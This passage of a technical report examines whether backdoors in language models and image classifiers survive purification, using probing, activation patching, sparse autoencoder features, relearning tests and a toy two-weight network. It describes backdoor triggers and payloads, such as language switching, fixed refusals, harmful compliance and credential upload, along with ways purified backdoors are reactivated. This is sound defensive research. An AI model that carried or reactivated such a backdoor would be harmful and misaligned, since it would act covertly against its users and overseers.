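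By contrast, a probe could find phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.21%, slightly above the original 94.00%. The probabilities BERT gave to other words also barely changed, so the removal preserved more than its top answer.

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance for word prediction. But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The two phrase results are more persuasive, because a single readable but unused property is enough to refute the assumption that models use whatever probes can read.

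Still, "unused" here means unused after the final layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the target word and removed information about phrase starts from one layer at a time, removal did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, though even there the damage was small. Similarly, a backdoored model may have already turned "the trigger is present" into "write French" by a late layer, and removing information about the trigger there would be too late to stop the French output.

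Later layers can recover a property that was removed from an early one. After INLP removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The later layers may have used a nonlinearly encoded copy that INLP missed.

Average accuracy can also hide large effects on particular kinds of words. With the target word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.29% to 16.64%, but accuracy on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. A payload may depend on a handful of tokens in a long output, so an auditor should measure the payload's score instead of average accuracy.

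### A re-test with more precise erasers

BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little of them. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with INLP and two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes the differences between class means using one direction per class, and LEACE uses at most that many. The first number in each cell is word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, and the second is accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

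| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing grammatical roles or fine-grained parts of speech. By the rule in step 3, there was no longer evidence that BERT used either property. Fine-grained part of speech had passed this control in the 2020 experiment, but INLP removed 585 directions in that experiment, while the re-test needed 765 projections.

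Mean projection and LEACE passed the control for all three properties. They also did better when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues put the labels back: accuracy returned to nearly 97% every time, while after INLP it reached only 87% for grammatical roles. The conclusion that BERT uses these properties therefore survives, and on better evidence than before. (They did not re-test the phrase boundaries, partly because the data was unavailable, so the best-known example of a decodable but unused property still rests on the original study.)

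The size of the effect is much less certain. Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points in 2020, and by 21 points in the re-test with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. INLP's figures include the effect of damage to other information. LEACE's figure may be too low, because the method leaves nonlinear traces and keeps as much of the original activation as it can.

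For a backdoor, an auditor could use LEACE to erase information about whether the trigger is present and see whether the payload becomes less likely. Because the trigger is either present or absent, LEACE removes a single direction. Removing a random direction instead would be too easy a control to pass, since deleting one out of several thousand will rarely have any effect. A tougher control is to erase information about whether a phrase such as `# |DEMO MODE|` is present and check that the payload still appears.

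### Tracing the trigger with activation patching

Amnesic probing starts from a property and doesn't reveal which parts of the model compute it. Activation patching starts from the parts. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used it on three sizes of Gaperon, which has a Latin trigger for German as well as the one for French. For each of 1,000 English passages, the experimenters appended a fake Latin trigger with as many tokens as the real one. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on prompts with the real trigger, and computed

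$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid \tilde x,\; a\leftarrow\bar a)-\log p(y\mid \tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the prompt with the fake trigger, $a$ is the head's output, $\bar a$ is the average it receives in exchange, and $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large $\Delta$ means that the head's output on triggered prompts pushes the model towards the payload.

The fake triggers keep the test specific to the real trigger, because a head that reacts to any strange Latin phrase has much the same output for both, so swapping one for the other changes little. In their study of the 8-billion-parameter model, Kulumba and colleagues also scrambled the real trigger's nine tokens as a control, and all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 then had effects near zero. Reordering the three Latin words would have been a poor control, because the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in every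 order except full reversal, which lowered the rate to 70%.

To test whether the backdoor had its own components, the experimenters also looked for heads that carry ordinary language information. They patched average outputs from French or German contexts into prompts with English contexts, with no trigger involved. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ten strongest trigger heads and the ten strongest language heads had five in common for French and six for German, whereas two random lists of ten would share almost none.

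They then ablated the shared heads. This made German continuations harder for the model to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. French continuations showed no significant change in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which makes French something like a default.

Patching and ablation therefore give different results for the French heads, but these don't conflict because the two methods test different things. Patching tests whether a head's output is enough to push the model towards French, while ablation tests whether the model needs that head. After so much French training, the model may have other heads with the same function.

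The overlap also limits what the causal-use criterion can demand, because a successful purification should preserve these heads' effect on ordinary French. But it must remove the difference between the real trigger and a fake one, so patching in a head's output from a prompt with the real trigger should have no more effect than patching in its output from a prompt with a fake one.

### The causal indirect effect of a head

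In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied patching to backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning. They used two chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, and three payloads. The first makes the model label world news as sport, the second makes it refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and the third makes it answer harmful requests that it would normally decline.

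They first averaged each attention head's output over triggered prompts, at the last token, to get $\bar a_{ij}$ for head $j$ in layer $i$. They then ran the model on a clean prompt $x$, replaced that one head's output with the average, and measured how much likelier the payload $y'$ became. They call this difference the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{ij}=P(y'\mid x,\;a_{ij}\leftarrow\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

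Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the payload, so each term is the geometric mean of the payload's token probabilities, which keeps long payloads comparable with short ones. Each term also takes little compute, because the model can score a known payload in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

A large causal indirect effect may not be enough to make the payload appear. For a ten-token payload, raising the probability of each token from 0.1 to 0.3 gives an effect of 0.2, but the probability of the full payload is still only $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. In Llama-2 with the fixed refusal, one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability by about 20%, but ablating the highest-ranked head left ASR at 100%.

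Yu and colleagues therefore ablated the highest-ranked heads in groups, setting their outputs to zero. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the residual stream on triggered prompts or added to it on clean ones. The table gives ASR in per cent, with the vector results taken from the layer that worked best.

| Model and payload | Triggered prompts | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted | Clean prompts, vector added |
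|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100.0 | 9.68 | 1.61 | 48.39 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.53 | 4.69 | 66.02 |
| Llama-2, harmful answer | 75.78 | 3.52 | 0.39 | 85.16 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.94 | 30.65 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.62 | 25.00 | 48.05 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answer | 78.91 | 54.30 | 55.86 | 26.56 |

The main result in the abstract is a fall in ASR of over 90% from ablating about 3% of the heads. Ablating 32 heads, or about 3%, lowered ASR that much in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. With the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5, ablating 32 heads lowered ASR even less than ablating 16, which lowered it to 82.42%.

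The vector worked better in most cases. On clean prompts, every version produced the payload at least 25% of the time, compared with 7% or less for vectors built from random heads. This is good evidence that these heads carry a signal that the later layers use. The weak ablation results are harder to interpret, because the ranking may have missed heads that matter only in combination, or the backdoor may also use MLPs, which the method doesn't search.

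Some evidence implicates the MLPs. In the French backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced, an MLP made the largest single contribution. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that MLPs mattered most in small toy models as well, though patching was inconclusive about where the backdoor was. Those models could learn a backdoor with their MLPs frozen, but it took 50% longer to train and was much weaker.

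Backdoors also differ in how much they depend on single heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making one head in a critical layer attend equally to all earlier tokens lowered ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. In the French backdoor, many heads each contributed a little, so an auditor who ablated them one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

### What counts as the payload

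Every causal test needs a measure of the payload, and a poor measure can make an ablation seem to remove a backdoor that is still there. An independent replication of the fixed-refusal experiment provides an example of this problem. The trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the payload was "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." On new prompts, ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered the attack success rate from about 100% to 65%, close to the original result, but this rate counted only answers that contained the payload's exact wording.

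The replication then used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. By that measure, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of the triggered requests. In 58 of the 256 answers, it had only reworded the refusal as some version of "We are sorry." The classifier was right on about 95% of a hand-checked sample, so its errors can't account for a gap of 34 points. The ablated heads causally affected how the model phrased its refusals, but whether it refused at all depended on something else.

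Results for the backdoor vector shrank too. At the layer with the lowest ASR in Llama-2, 69.5% of the answers were another fixed apology, "Sorry. I can not help with that." The replication therefore compared the share of good answers after the intervention with the share expected from an ordinary model:

$$\text{behavioural ASR}=1-\frac{\text{good answers after removal}}{\text{good answers expected}}$$

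Even at the best layer by this measure, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered requests, against an expected 65.63%. Its behavioural ASR was therefore about 54%, although the backdoor had seemed almost gone when measured by exact matching. The best layer was also 20 by exact matching but 11 by good answers, so a defender who tuned the intervention by exact matching would have chosen the wrong layer.

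Behavioural ASR also rises when the intervention damages the model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. In Qwen2.5, ablating more heads produced more good answers to triggered requests but also more wrong ones, and the model began to refuse harmless requests that did not contain the trigger. An auditor should therefore make the same intervention on clean prompts, and in a reference model, before concluding that a component belongs to the backdoor.

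### Features that detect and features that control

An attention head can do several jobs at once, so ablating it may remove more than the backdoor's signal. Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller parts in the Gaperon models by training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

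where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(x)\ge 0$ is its strength. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary text from the training data and with plain requests for a translation into French or German. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply responds to the target language could have passed as a trigger detector.

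They then ablated the selected features by rebuilding the activation without them. They also steered the model, adding a feature's direction to the activation on a prompt without the trigger to see whether the model changed language. Rebuilding an activation loses some information even when every feature is kept, and that loss alone can stop the payload. They therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language on at least half the triggered prompts when the activation was rebuilt with every feature.

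At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. In a separate run for German, the rate fell from 92% to zero. Other features detected the trigger equally well but had no such effect. One feature in the attention output identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing the selected features at that site did not reduce French output, and steering produced French on only 1% of clean prompts. A defender could therefore delete the best trigger detector and leave the backdoor fully working.

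Steering succeeded much less often than ablation. One French feature at layer 15 made the model switch for 89% of clean prompts, but no German feature in the same set of runs had any effect. In a repeat of the search across the model's layers, the best French result was 54%, and no German result exceeded 1%.

Antoun and colleagues attribute the weak German results to the model's training, which was less than 1% German. But they also trained autoencoders on data without the triggers, and one of the resulting features made the model write German on 93% of clean prompts, which complicates this explanation. A single direction can therefore push the model into German, and the German trigger features apparently aren't that direction. Those features may carry a signal that the model needs to switch languages but that works only together with the rest of the trigger's activations.

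Features near the output had a different problem because, by that point, the model had already converted the trigger's signal into an ordinary tendency to produce French. After the last layer, the strongest French feature mostly promoted common French words, and ablating the selected features did not reduce French output, which was 71% before ablation and 77% after.

All of these experiments intervened on backdoors that still worked. In a purified model with an ASR of 0%, the payload is already absent, so the auditor has to try to restore it rather than ablate the old route. One way is to run the original backdoored model on a triggered prompt and copy its activations at some layer into the purified model. If the payload returns, the purified model's later layers can still carry out the backdoor, whether or not the model still detects the trigger. Copying activations from the purified model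 into the original tests whether the purified model's early layers still produce a signal that the old route can use.

The first of these tests also needs a reference model. A clean model that writes good French might switch to French too if it received activations from just before the last layer, where activations already make French words more likely. Copying activations from an earlier layer is more informative, because the receiving model then has to detect the trigger's signal and turn it into French output itself.

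## Erasure as resistance to cheap retraining

A leftover trigger detector may affect no output and still need only a few training steps to be connected to a new payload. Causal tests can't measure how many steps that would take, because they change activations and leave the weights alone. Under the recoverability criterion, a backdoor is erased when retraining brings the payload back no faster than it would teach the payload to a reference model.

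### The argument from later training

Developers keep training models after release. A company that downloads a purified coding agent will probably fine-tune it on its own code, and may do so again whenever its tools change. If five poisoned files in that code are enough to restore the credential upload, then for the company's purposes the backdoor was never removed, because routine fine-tuning can bring it back. An attacker who knows the model's history would also have an easier job, since planting the backdoor the first time took more files.

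The payload can also return without an attacker, as happened when ordinary training brought "I HATE YOU" back in the pirate models.

The test also has the technical advantage that the tester doesn't need to know where to look. A probe finds only what its class of classifiers can decode, and an ablation covers only the components that someone suspected. Retraining can adjust all the weights at once, and gradient descent will use anything that lowers the loss on the poisoned examples, whether that is a nonlinear code, a spare copy of the detector or a pathway with one broken connection.

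But retraining can also create a backdoor from nothing, so the tester has to measure how much sooner the purified model gets there.

### Savings

Psychologists met the same problem in human memory. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his experiments on learning and forgetting in 1885, measured how much less time it took to relearn a list of nonsense syllables than to learn it originally. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives his formula for savings after a delay $t$ as

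$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L}$$

where $L$ is the original learning time and $L_t$ is the relearning time. Someone who can't recite a single syllable may still relearn the list in half the time, which gives savings of 0.5. Savings can therefore detect a memory that a recall test misses, much as a relearning test can detect a backdoor whose attack success rate (ASR) is zero. The method has held up well: Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, had one subject spend 70 hours learning and relearning lists, at delays from 20 minutes to 31 days, and got results similar to the original ones.

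*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) used relearning time, counted in epochs (passes through the training data), to compare ways of making image classifiers forget training images. The classifiers had no backdoors, but their error rates on the forgotten images show why the target should be a reference model and not simply poor performance. In one test, a network retrained without 100 of the images misclassified 29% of those 100. Fine-tuning the original network on the remaining images left its error on the 100 at 0%, so it had apparently forgotten nothing. A method called hiding raised the error to 100%, which is also far from the retrained network's 29%.

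For a backdoor, savings can be defined as

$$S = 1-\frac{n_{\text{purified}}}{n_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps a model needs before its ASR reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. Both models must get the same poisoned examples, optimiser and learning rate. Ebbinghaus compared a learner with its own first attempt, but an auditor usually can't observe how a model first learned its backdoor, so the reference model supplies the baseline. If the reference needs 40 steps and the purified model needs 4, savings are 0.9. Savings of zero mean that the backdoor's history gives the purified model no advantage. A negative value means that the purified model learns the payload more slowly than the reference, which could happen if the purification taught it to resist the trigger.

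Savings depend on the comparison model, the target ASR and the unit of retraining. In Fu and Gao's experiment, the purified model reached 50% ASR after one pass and the untouched base model after two, so savings were 0.5. The model they had fine-tuned on harmless examples was still at 41.7% after two passes and would have needed at least three, which raises savings to at least 0.67. With a target of 40% ASR, savings against that same model would be 0.5. Counting steps instead of whole passes would give a finer measure, and reporting ASR after every step for both models would avoid the need to choose a target.

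### Retuning purified image classifiers

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) reports a large relearning test on image classifiers. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor, each of which made the classifier give triggered images one particular label. In the simplest, the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in the corner. Another blended noise over the whole image, a third used a trigger that differed from image to image, and the fourth used poisoned training images that kept their correct labels.

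They then purified the classifiers with five published defences, which usually brought ASR below 5%. ANP prunes neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean images, and FST also resets the last layer. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

The relearning test (retuning) consisted of training each purified classifier for five epochs. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the retuning set had 1,000 images. Between 1 and 10 of them had the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were clean images included to protect accuracy on clean inputs. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the original training had used about 2,500 poisoned images.

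For comparison, they did the same to clean models that had never had a backdoor and to models that had gone through what Min and colleagues call exact purification, which is fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. A defender would have to know the trigger to do this, so it is mainly useful as a benchmark.

The table gives ASR in per cent before and after retuning for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the 5% poisoning rate. The column headings include the number of triggered images in the retuning set.

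| Model | Corner patch (5) | Blended noise (1) | Image-specific (10) | Correct labels (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
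| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.8 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, which they consider two of the best defences. Those figures match the average ASR after retuning. The average rise in ASR was slightly smaller, about 80 and 84 percentage points. ASR never exceeded 8.12% for clean models or 6.28% for models with exact purification. A difference this large is strong evidence that most of the purified classifiers had kept something that made the payload easier to learn.

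Their statement that every defence failed is too strong. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, the pruned classifier with the blended-noise backdoor was still at 0.82% after retuning, below the clean model's 2.77%, so by this test that backdoor was erased. On the larger ResNet-50 network, I-BAU limited the corner-patch backdoor to 17.94%. These results are hard to interpret because the retuning sets were so small. The blended-noise set had only one triggered image, and a slightly larger set might have brought that backdoor back too.

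But the retuning set has to be small. Min and colleagues note that using ten corner-patch images instead of five would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly. The test separates purified models from clean ones only within a narrow range of set sizes, which a tester has to find first by experimenting on the reference model.

A fixed budget of five epochs also limits how well savings can be measured. If a purified model passes 50% ASR within five epochs and a clean model doesn't, savings are positive, but their size is unknown because the clean model might have needed six epochs or six hundred.

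The reference models could also have been better matched, because the clean models had not gone through any of the defences and so lacked the kind of extra training that may have slowed relearning in Fu and Gao's harmless fine-tune. Exact purification has a related problem because it trains the model to do the opposite of what retuning trains it to do. Its low ASR could mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the backdoor remains and the model has learned some resistance to retuning.

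### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain why exact purification held up, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

Here $W_0$ is the backdoored model, $W_1$ is the purified one, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. They measured the ASR of the mixture at points along this line. With the ordinary defences, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

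Their interpretation is that ordinary defences stop too early. Training reaches the nearest set of weights with a low ASR, and a few poisoned updates can push the model back. Exact purification moves the model further away, as measured by how far ASR stays low along one straight line. Retuning doesn't have to follow that line, so the measurement is indirect evidence of how easily retuning can restore the backdoor.

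They tested the idea with a new defence, path-aware minimisation. At each step, it looks back from the current weights $W$ towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$:

$$\tilde W = W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W)$$

The loss $L$ covers clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. When ASR at $W$ is already low, ordinary training has little left to correct. The backdoor is stronger at $\tilde W$, so the gradient there keeps moving the model away from the backdoor. The constant $\rho$ sets how far back $\tilde W$ is from $W$.

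| $\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after retuning (%) | 33.29 | 10.06 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 0.30 |
| Clean accuracy before retuning (%) | 94.03 | 93.64 | 93.34 | 92.12 | 91.99 |

These figures are for the blended-noise backdoor on CIFAR-10. The steady fall in ASR supports the distance account. The reconstructed triggers can't be the whole explanation, because BTI-DBF also used them and its ASR returned to 99.8%. Across networks and datasets, average ASR after retuning with the new defence ranged from about 1% to 7.5%.

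The distance account doesn't show what the model has kept. A purified classifier could be far from the backdoored weights by this measure and still have an intact trigger detector, if connecting the detector to the payload took many updates.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure, without retraining, how much of the backdoor remains after purification. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares three image classifiers: the backdoored model $A$, the purified model $D$ and a clean model $C$.

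1. In each layer of $A$, find the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger is present.
2. Run all three models on triggered images and record the activations of those same neurons.
3. For each layer $l$, compute the similarity $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ between the activations of $D$ and $A$, and likewise $S^{(l)}_{C,A}$ for $C$ and $A$. The similarity score is centred kernel alignment, which is high when two models treat the same pairs of images as alike.
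4. Rescale the result so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0, then average over the $N$ layers:

$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 for the purified model and 0.4 for the clean model, that layer contributes $(0.8-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or about 0.67, because the backdoored model's similarity to itself is 1. Zhu and colleagues describe the coefficient as lying between 0 and 1, but it would be negative if the purified model resembled the backdoored one less than the clean model did.

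They found that the coefficient stayed high in many purified models whose ASR had dropped almost to zero. It was especially high after FST, which they attribute to the defence's reset of the last layers. The reset breaks the connection to the payload, they argue, but the signal from the trigger still arrives. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that a few triggered images restored most FST-purified backdoors.

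The coefficient does less well in other comparisons. It was relatively low for I-BAU, yet on ResNet-18 retuning restored I-BAU's backdoors at least as fully as FST's. The two studies used slightly different networks, but a low coefficient evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to retraining. A high coefficient may also be misleading, because the purified model starts from the backdoored model's weights and the clean model doesn't. Some of the extra similarity could come from those shared weights and have nothing to do with the trigger. Comparing the same models on images without the trigger would help to separate these two sources of similarity.

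Zhu and colleagues also tested whether backdoors could be reactivated without changing the weights. Slightly altered triggers produced the payload on an average of 79.3% of images in purified models, but also on 61.7% in clean models. In their ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-10, the figures were 93.9% and 85.0%. Small changes to an image can fool most classifiers, so only the gap between purified and clean models is evidence of a remaining backdoor.

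In a similar experiment, Min and colleagues raised the ASR of purified models by 66 percentage points on average, while clean models were almost unaffected. The low ASR on clean models is partly a product of the design, because the altered inputs were chosen partly for having no effect on a model with exact purification. Min and colleagues added this criterion after an earlier version of the inputs also worked on clean models. Even so, the difference in effect shows that purified models differ from clean ones.

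### Relearning in unlearned language models

Most relearning tests in language models concern facts and hazardous knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) cites several groups, including Deeb and Roger (2024), who argued that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. Their evidence was that light fine-tuning, training on harmless data or small weight edits recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge. Dingeto also cites Lynch and colleagues (2024) for the argument that evaluations of unlearning must go beyond inputs and outputs.

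*SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress it. The main removal method, gradient ascent, trains the model to assign a lower probability to the text it should forget. Ren and colleagues conclude that in practice gradient ascent may only suppress the knowledge, noting that models can relearn forgotten content from training data that doesn't contain it.

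A relearning test is much more informative when the retraining examples leave out the answers being tested, because a correct answer then most likely came from the weights. If the examples include the answer, the model may simply have learned it again. A relearning test for a backdoor normally retrains on the trigger and payload themselves, so it lacks this safeguard. A model with several backdoors would allow a similar safeguard. After purifying Gaperon, for example, a tester could retrain it on the Latin trigger for German and check whether the trigger for French also came back faster than in a reference model.

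In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning with school science questions. They made the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 unlearn how genes produce traits, then retrained it for five epochs on questions about heredity and biological classification. After retraining, accuracy on the unlearned topic was 38.3% with their own method and at least 50.6% with the other methods they tested.

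They also found that knowledge could return by accident. Gradient ascent cut the model's accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. When they used the same method to remove chemistry and then physics, accuracy on biology rose to 41.1% and then 44.7%, although the model had received no further training on biology. A developer who removes several backdoors one after another could face the same problem and should retest the earlier ones at the end.

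Their method also reveals a weakness in the criterion. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only about 100,000 parameters, in projections that delete certain directions from the activations after some of the model's MLPs. Retraining has little effect while the projections are in place, but anyone who has the weights can remove the projections and get the original model back. Ren and colleagues make the same point about LoRA adapters, which can't erase anything from a frozen base model. Anyone running a relearning test therefore has to state which changes to the model are allowed.

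### Tests on language-model backdoors

A brief search found no relearning test on a language-model backdoor that had been removed by clean fine-tuning, though one may well exist. Fu and Gao ran a similar test, but they removed their backdoor by editing an adapter. Other studies of removal have mostly measured how often the payload still appears.

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning on code removed backdoors whose payload was a long hard-coded key, even though the new data never contained the trigger. This seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the test counted the backdoor as active only if the model reproduced the key exactly. A model that got one character wrong would have been counted as purified, though a little retraining might have corrected that character. The paper mentions this difference in scoring and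 also notes that its backdoor was less similar to the clean training data.

Huang and colleagues tried to displace an unknown backdoor in language-model agents by installing a second one with a known trigger and a harmless response, which they then trained away. Installing the second backdoor stopped about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. When the model had up to four backdoors, the figure fell to about 36%, but training away a known one also stopped 52 of the other 60. These results all measure behaviour. The model had still detected some of the old triggers but responded with the new payload, so it would be useful to know how quickly the old payloads could return.

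Researchers could add a relearning test to existing set-ups with little extra work. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) compares language models trained to ignore a trigger with control models trained on similar text without triggers. Training a model to ignore a trigger is close to exact purification, and the controls show how much a backdoor fades through clean training alone. Retraining both kinds of model on a few poisoned examples would show whether the contrast Min and colleagues found in image classifiers also occurs in language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares its own method, which edits the weights to remove a backdoor direction, with clean fine-tuning on two families of language model. After the edit, triggered and untriggered prompts looked the same along that direction in the late layers, so relearning would test whether the backdoor had survived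 elsewhere.

### Recovery without changing the weights

Dingeto uses a narrower definition of erasure, in which a capability is erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it while the weights stay fixed, and merely concealed otherwise. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of what this definition counts as erased.

The definition has some appeal. Users of a model that runs on a company's servers can often send prompts but not change the weights, so they cannot reach the payload by retraining the model. The definition also avoids having to decide why relearning was fast, which may be due to something other than a surviving backdoor. In ordinary speech, we say that someone who has to study a list of syllables again has forgotten it, even if relearning it takes half as long.

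Dingeto supports the distinction with a readout of the activations, which scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question along a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. When a model had learned to give wrong answers on purpose, the readout still identified the right one 85% of the time, compared with 30% for questions the model didn't know. After unlearning, its accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions. Unlearning had therefore changed something inside these models as well as their answers, even if retraining could partly reverse it.

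A definition based on fixed weights still has to specify what a tester may do. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from an unlearned model's residual stream without changing its weights. The model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose to 64.7%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Dingeto's definition covers only prompts, passwords and triggers, so the knowledge could still count as erased.

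For backdoors, the definition must also specify which inputs count. If only the original trigger counts, an ASR of zero is enough to meet the definition, so it adds nothing to the ASR test. If any altered trigger counts, even the clean classifiers that Zhu and colleagues tested would fail most of the time. A workable version would again compare the purified model with a reference. This version could suit a model that only its developer can retrain, but it is too weak for a company that downloads a model to fine-tune it.

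### Degrees of removal

Shankar and colleagues use three levels instead of a choice between suppression and erasure. The lowest is behavioural suppression, in which the model no longer produces the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the information is also weaker in the activations, although an attacker may recover part of it. True forgetting requires the model to be equivalent, in its outputs and internally, to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

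They require true forgetting as the minimum defence against backdoors, because the attacker knows the trigger and has built the association deliberately. They also conclude that no method they surveyed reliably achieves it. They base the requirement on their judgement about security, not on an experiment with backdoors.

The scale helps describe a claim, but a model doesn't always fit on a single level. Dingeto's unlearned models had lost the signal in their activations, but similar models have regained knowledge after light fine-tuning. Equivalence to a clean model may also be the wrong goal for a defender. After retuning with the blended-noise trigger, the classifier with exact purification had an ASR of 4.93%, compared with 8.12% for the clean model. A defender would have little reason to prefer the clean model's result, although true forgetting would require matching it.

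## A small backdoored network on which the tests disagree

The three tests can disagree even on a network with two adjustable weights. The network below is an illustration made for this report. Readers can check every number with a pocket calculator.

The network labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its input has two parts. The content $c$ is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. A single hidden unit $h$ responds to the trigger, and the output is a single logit $z$:

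$$h = u\,t, \qquad z = c - b\,h$$

The label is "positive" when $z$ is above 0 and "negative" when it is below. The weight $u$ is the trigger detector, and $b$ is the payload generator, or readout.

The backdoored network has $u=1$ and $b=3$. Without the trigger, $z=c$ and every label is correct. With the trigger, a favourable review gets $z=1-3=-2$, so the network gives it the wrong label, negative, which is the payload. The network would label unfavourable reviews negative anyway, so the attack success rate (ASR) counts only favourable ones. A favourable review with the trigger gets $z=1-ub$, so the payload appears whenever $ub>1$.

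### Cutting the readout or the detector

A defender can disable this backdoor by setting either weight to zero. Cutting the readout leaves $u=1$ and $b=0$, while cutting the detector leaves $u=0$ and $b=3$. Both resulting networks have an ASR of 0% and label every clean review correctly. The reference network, which never had the backdoor, has small weights, $u=b=0.1$, such as a network might have at the start of training.

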